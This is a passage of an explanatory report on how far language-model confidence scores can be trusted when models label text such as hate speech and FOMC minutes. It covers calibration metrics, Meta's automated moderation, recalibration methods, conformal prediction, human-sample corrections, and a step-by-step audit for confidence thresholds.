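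A low ECE does not mean that a model is fair. A model that follows the stereotype in 99% of sentences, with a confidence of 0.99, is perfectly calibrated. A model that chooses between the pronouns at random, with a confidence of 0.50, is also perfectly calibrated if its choices match the stereotype half the time. Sabir and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-J and Falcon3 as the fairest models on WinoBias, partly because they had the lowest Gender-ECE.

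Adjusting the models' probabilities to match the human labels cut the ECE on WinoBias to about a third of its previous value, but it also moved some predictions across 0.50 and so changed the preferred pronoun. Qwen2.5-7B's choices matched the stereotype in 61.1% of sentences before the adjustment and 76.4% afterwards. Sabir and colleagues acknowledge that such adjustments do not reduce bias. The same could happen in moderation. If a platform's annotators regularly overlook insults aimed at women, adjusting a classifier to their labels would make it more confident that those insults are harmless.

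## What can be done with an unreliable confidence score

Researchers who label text with a language model sometimes keep only the labels the model is most confident about, hoping to remove errors. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) describes a case where this made the results worse.

The researchers used about 4,000 sentences from 37 sets of minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. GPT-5-nano rated each sentence from 0 ("dovish", favouring looser monetary policy) to 100 ("hawkish", favouring tighter policy) and stated its confidence. To measure the stance on each date, they subtracted the number of dovish sentences from the number of hawkish ones and divided by the total. They then estimated how much this measure rose with the change in consumer prices.

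| Labels | Estimated slope | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.0855 | 70% |
| GPT-5-nano, all sentences | 0.0477 | 64% |
| GPT-5-nano, only confidence above 90 | 0.0261 | 40% |

The slope estimated from the model's labels was just over half the slope from human labels, and the confidence filter reduced it to less than a third. All three slopes were statistically significant, so a researcher who saw only the last row would have had no sign that the slope had shrunk.

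Even random labelling errors can shrink a slope like this. Suppose every sentence is either hawkish or dovish, and the model gets 20% of each kind wrong. If 80% of the sentences on one date are hawkish, the true stance is 0.60, but the model's labels give 0.36. If the sentences are evenly split, the true and measured stances are both zero. All differences between dates shrink to 60% of their true size, and so does the slope.

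Removing errors should reverse some of this shrinkage, but the filter increased it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to miscalibrated confidence, but a filter also changes which sentences the analysis includes. If the committee expresses its worries about inflation in hedged language, and the model is less confident about hedged sentences, the filter removes much of the evidence of those worries. That could happen even with perfectly calibrated confidence, so calibration alone does not make filtering safe.

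### An audit of 14 social science measures

Wang and colleagues then tested eight models on 14 qualities that social scientists measure in text, including politeness, humour and hate speech. The models gave ratings from 0 to 100. A rating counted as correct if it was within a set distance of the human score, such as 10 points.

The average expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across models. Token probability was better calibrated on the four open models for which the researchers could calculate it, with ECEs from 0.18 to 0.23. The ECE of P(True) ranged from 0.36 to 0.69. GPT-5-mini's ratings had the highest average correlation with people's (0.605), but its stated confidence was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.466.

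GPT-5-mini's ECE also differed sharply between two similar categories, at 0.077 for offensiveness and 0.780 for hate speech, although its ratings ordered the texts about equally well in both (correlations of 0.670 and 0.627). Part of the difference may come from the scales. The researchers stretched the statistical scale for the human hate-speech scores to run from 0 to 100, and the prompt explained little more than that higher meant more hateful. If harmless comments score 30 on that scale, a model that rates them all near 0 will be wrong every time, even if it correctly identifies them as harmless.

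The audit shows that a user can't take these confidence scores literally. The researchers measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so the audit doesn't show whether confident ratings were more accurate than the others.

### What Meta does with confident decisions

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), language models remove posts from human review queues in certain circumstances when the company is "highly confident" that the posts do not break its rules. Meta also raised the confidence it requires to take posts down, after estimating that 10 to 20% of its removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. The report does not explain how Meta measures confidence or how often the posts it clears turn out to break the rules.

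Automated systems made 81% of Facebook's removals in the European Union from January to June 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The share was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct, and 15% for bullying and harassment. These systems include tools that match copies of known material, so the figures don't measure how much Meta trusts language models.

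In March 2026, Meta announced that it would move further towards automation, deploying more advanced AI over the next few years and relying less on outside companies for moderation (Meta, 2026). *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that Meta will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where a system has consistently beaten existing ones in all tests. People will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Neither announcement mentions a confidence threshold.

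The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced about half of human moderation requests, and that Meta plans to raise this share above 90% for some types of content. The company says its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, November 2026) summarizes a Guardian report in which staff said the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

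Outsiders cannot tell from the published figures whether Meta's confidence scores are reliable. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in 12 was a mistake. Precision does not cover harmful posts that a model wrongly cleared. Meta's estimates of how common violations are should include those posts, but its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is starting to use AI for these estimates too. If the AI that measures violations wrongly clears the same posts as the AI that enforces the rules, the estimates will leave them out.

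### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017. It raises each label's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the model less confident. To choose *T*, the user needs the model's label probabilities for a sample of texts with reference labels. The user picks the *T* that gives the lowest average penalty, −ln *p'*, where *p'* is the reference label's probability after rescaling by *T*. A few hundred texts may be enough, because the user is choosing only one number.

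For the 200 comments at the start of this report, which the model labelled as sexist or not sexist, the best temperature is about 1.6.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy | Labels | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 40 | 16 |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE from 0.065 to 0.028 but leaves the AUROC at 0.64, because with two labels it never changes the order of the scores. The same 15 errors therefore remain in the group with the highest confidence. The user can estimate the number of errors in that group more accurately, but finding them is no easier.

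With three labels, temperature scaling can change how tweets rank by confidence. Suppose one tweet has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.55, 0.45 and 0. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.53, so the second tweet now has the higher confidence score. The new ranking is not necessarily better.

Temperature scaling also cannot lower a two-label confidence from above 0.5 to below it. This matters when the score estimates how likely an answer is to be right, because a model may be right much less than half the time. Wang and colleagues compared temperature scaling with three other methods, including Platt scaling, which can also shift all the scores up or down. They fitted each method to 1,000 human-labelled texts per dataset. For GPT-5-mini, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.533 to 0.031, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.256. The Brier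 score was 0.157 with Platt scaling and 0.249 with temperature scaling, which is almost the same as the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer temperature scaling, arguing that the other methods squeeze the scores into a narrow range and make them uninformative. But Platt scaling, like temperature scaling, normally keeps the scores in the same order. If the best-fitting scores are all close together, the original scores most likely contained little information about which ratings were correct, and temperature scaling can't add any.

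### Soft-label distillation

Wang and colleagues' own fix is to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a larger model's ratings of texts and its confidence scores. They divide the rating scale into ten classes (11 for the FOMC sentences) and turn each of GPT-5-nano's ratings, with its confidence score, into a soft label, which assigns a probability to every class. With ten classes and a confidence of 90%, the chosen class gets a probability of 0.90 and the other nine share the remaining 0.10. They then train BERT to reproduce these probabilities.

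Distillation reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) over nine datasets from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248. ECE fell from 0.365 to 0.106 for politeness, but only from 0.659 to 0.468 for hate speech. Platt scaling reduced GPT-5-nano's average ECE to 0.023, but it needed human labels, which distillation needs only to check the result.

BERT is less overconfident than GPT-5-nano, the model it copies, probably because GPT-5-nano gives similar texts different ratings. Suppose GPT-5-nano puts two nearly identical comments in different classes, each with 90% confidence. If BERT can't tell the comments apart, its best prediction is a probability of about 0.46 for each of those classes.

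This method works only where the large model is inconsistent. If GPT-5-nano rates every tweet that condemns sexism as hateful with 90% confidence, BERT will learn from those soft labels to make the same mistake with the same confidence.

### Training confidence to follow human disagreement

A developer who wants confidence to reflect how divided people are can train a model on the annotators' individual votes. Lu and colleagues did this in two stages. They first trained the model on examples that contained a label, a confidence and an explanation, including reasons people might disagree. Texts on which annotators agreed counted more towards learning the label, and divided texts counted more towards learning the explanation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations and confidence close to the annotators' vote shares.

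The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on offensive language. The last column is the average difference between the model's probability for a label and the share of annotators who chose it.

| Training | Accuracy | Difference from annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.269 |
| Majority labels only | 81.7% | 0.196 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | 80.4% | 0.173 |
| Full method | 83.6% | 0.160 |

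Ordinary training on majority labels accounted for most of the improvement on this task, but the confidence examples mattered more for sarcasm. With Llama 3.1 8B, they reduced the difference from 0.313 to 0.134, and the full method reduced it to 0.126. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without the reinforcement learning.

The skill transferred only partly to new tasks. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3 on sarcasm and tested it on offensive language, the difference was 0.228, compared with 0.269 without training and 0.160 after training on offensive language. So a developer would probably need several human votes per text for each new category. A platform that applies a written rule would still need a separate estimate of whether a post breaks it.

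### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to report its doubts. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

If the model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, its average reward is 0.49 when it states a confidence of 0.70, but only 0.40 when it states 1.0. A model that is right with probability *p* gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating *p*. Since *p*² rises with *p*, being right more often still increases the reward.

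Lu and colleagues penalized the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the annotators' share instead of the squared difference. This penalty would reward overconfidence if each text had only one reference label. A model that is right 70% of the time would have an average difference of 0.42 with a confidence score of 0.70, but 0.30 with a score of 1.0.

Using several annotators reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose 90% of people would choose a label. All five members of a random panel will choose it 59% of the time. The average difference between the confidence and the share of the panel choosing the label is 0.10 for a confidence of 1.0 but 0.12 for the correct confidence of 0.90, so the correct confidence gets the larger penalty. Squaring the difference would avoid this.

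Calibration rewards require access to the model's training, which most users of commercial models don't have. These rewards also train the model to predict whatever reference labels the developer supplies, including mistaken ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each text a set of possible labels instead of a single label with a confidence score. A user who wants the sets to contain the reference label at least 90% of the time can build them in three steps:

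1. Collect 99 texts with reference labels that played no part in training the model. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the reference label.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new text, include every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

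A tweet with probabilities of 0.90 for "sexist", 0.07 for "anti-sexist" and 0.03 for "neither" gets the set {sexist}. A tweet with 0.55, 0.45 and 0 gets {sexist, anti-sexist}, and the user can send it to a reviewer. In general, if the user accepts an error rate of *α*, the method guarantees that

$$P(\text{the set contains the reference label}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The 90% figure holds however badly calibrated the model is, because a poor model gets larger sets. But it is an average over new texts and over possible samples of 99 texts. With any one sample, the true figure will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

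The guarantee may not hold within each group. Suppose 90% of tweets are ordinary and their prediction sets contain the reference label 95% of the time, while the other 10% are counter-speech and their sets contain it only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which still meets the guarantee.

The guarantee also may not hold for the labels a user would accept without review. Suppose there are two possible labels and half the tweets get a set containing both. Those sets always include the correct label, so if 10% of all sets are wrong, the errors are all among the tweets with a single label. One in five of those labels is then wrong, although the user might have expected one in ten.

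A user can get a guarantee for each group by repeating the three steps separately with texts from that group. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine labelled texts per group, and a stable one requires many more. The user must also know which group a new text belongs to. This is easy when the groups are languages, but identifying counter-speech requires judging what the text means, which is the task the model does poorly.

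The standard guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that the new texts and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. It therefore does not hold when the data change, although Urbinati and colleagues write that conformal prediction remains valid even then. For example, if a political scandal brings a new kind of insult, the old threshold may no longer work.

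### Correcting an estimate with a random human-labelled sample

Some users only need a total, such as the share of comments that are hateful. They can correct the model's total without knowing which labels are wrong, by having people label a random sample. This idea underlies prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i}_{\text{model's share}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

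Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model labels comment *i* hateful and 0 otherwise, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the same for the human label, *N* is the number of comments and *n* is the sample size.

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 comments hateful, and people check a random 500. They disagree with it on 75: it wrongly flagged 65 and missed 10. The correction is (10 − 65)/500, or −11 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 19%, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. If people found 100 hateful comments in the sample, their labels alone would give 20% with a margin of 3.5 points, so adding the model's labels barely reduces the margin. With 25 disagreements instead of 75, the corrected estimate's margin would be about 2 points.

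Confidence can make the correction more efficient. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their method confidence-driven inference. People label more of the texts on which they expect the model to be wrong, and each checked text counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)\right]$$

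The user chooses *π<sub>i</sub>*, the probability that people will check text *i*, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If people check half of the low-confidence texts and a tenth of the high-confidence ones, each error they find in the first group counts twice and each error in the second counts ten times. On average, these weights exactly make up for the texts nobody checked, so poor confidence scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. In tests on politeness, political stance and bias, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%.

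The method works only if every text has some chance of being checked. Ordinary triage never checks confident labels, so no weighting can recover the errors among them. The chance also should not be too small. If people check only 1% of confident labels, each error they find counts as 100 in the estimate, which will vary widely from one sample to the next.

The same approach can correct the slope in the FOMC study. A regression slope is linear in the stance figures, so the slope of the human stance equals the slope of the model's stance plus the slope of the difference between the two. The difference had a slope of 0.0855 − 0.0477, or 0.0378. A researcher could have estimated this slope by having people label a random sample of sentences from each date. That would have been a better use of the model than discarding its less confident ratings.

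A moderator cannot use any of this to decide what to do with a particular post. The correction shows that the model flagged too many comments, but not which ones it flagged wrongly.

### Whose judgement the repairs depend on

All these repairs require reference labels, either to make the repair or to check that it worked. A critic can object that the repairs only move the problem to the choice of labels, because someone still has to decide whose labels count.

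Users can rely on a repaired score to support a narrow claim, such as "trained reviewers applying our written rule agree with 95% of the labels we accept". Even people who reject the rule can check that claim. But users can't treat the score as simply the probability that a comment is sexist.

A user can also test the same scores against several sets of labels. Suppose trained reviewers agree with 95% of the accepted labels, but a panel of women agrees with only 82%. The platform can then defend the threshold as a way to apply its rule, but not as a way to predict what women will find sexist. The gap may also be a reason to review the rule. If confidence doesn't separate correct labels from incorrect ones under any of the sets, the user can reject the score without deciding whose judgement is best.

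The choice of reference label also matters less when annotators agree. In Lu, Ma and colleagues' study of offensive language, all five annotators agreed on 42% of the tweets. For those tweets, the majority label, the soft label and each annotator's own label are the same, although a different panel might have disagreed. Errors on such texts are hard to attribute to the choice of reference label, so a user can look at them first.

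### An audit a user can run

Suppose a user wants to accept every label with a confidence of at least 0.90 and have people check the rest. The user could test that plan with the following audit, which uses about 800 human-labelled texts.

1. **Fix the setup.** Write down the rule, the model version, the exact prompt, the type of confidence score and the threshold. Reiter and colleagues found that small changes in task design can change the labels as well as the confidence.
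2. **Draw two samples.** Take 600 texts at random from those the model will label. Add 200 that are likely to be difficult, such as replies to abusive posts or texts containing reclaimed slurs. Use a keyword search to find them, not the model's confidence, and leave them out of the overall figures.
3. **Collect human labels.** Have at least three trained people label each text under the written rule without seeing the model's answer. Include members of the groups that the texts target, and keep every vote.
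4. **Count the errors above the threshold.** If the model is confident about 400 of the random texts and 20 of those labels are wrong, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8%. Do the same for the difficult texts and each targeted group, since an overall figure can hide large gaps. Small samples prove little. Even if none of 30 confident labels is wrong, the true error rate could be almost 10%.
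5. **Calculate the AUROC and ECE.** If the AUROC is close to 0.5, recalibration will not help, so stop using the score for triage. If the AUROC is high but the ECE is too, try Platt or temperature scaling. Fit it on half of the random sample and test it on the other half.
6. **Read the confident errors.** If most of them are of one kind, such as posts that quote an insult in order to condemn it, send all posts that contain quoted insults to people, whatever the model's confidence.
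7. **Repeat the count with other reference labels.** Use the majority vote, then the votes of each group of annotators. If the error rate above the threshold changes a lot, report the range.
8. **Keep checking.** After launch, send a random 2% of the accepted labels to people. If the model accepts 10,000 labels a day, that is 200 checks. An error rate of 5% would produce about ten errors a day, so a rise to 10% would usually be obvious within a few days. Repeat the whole audit whenever the model, the prompt or the rule changes.
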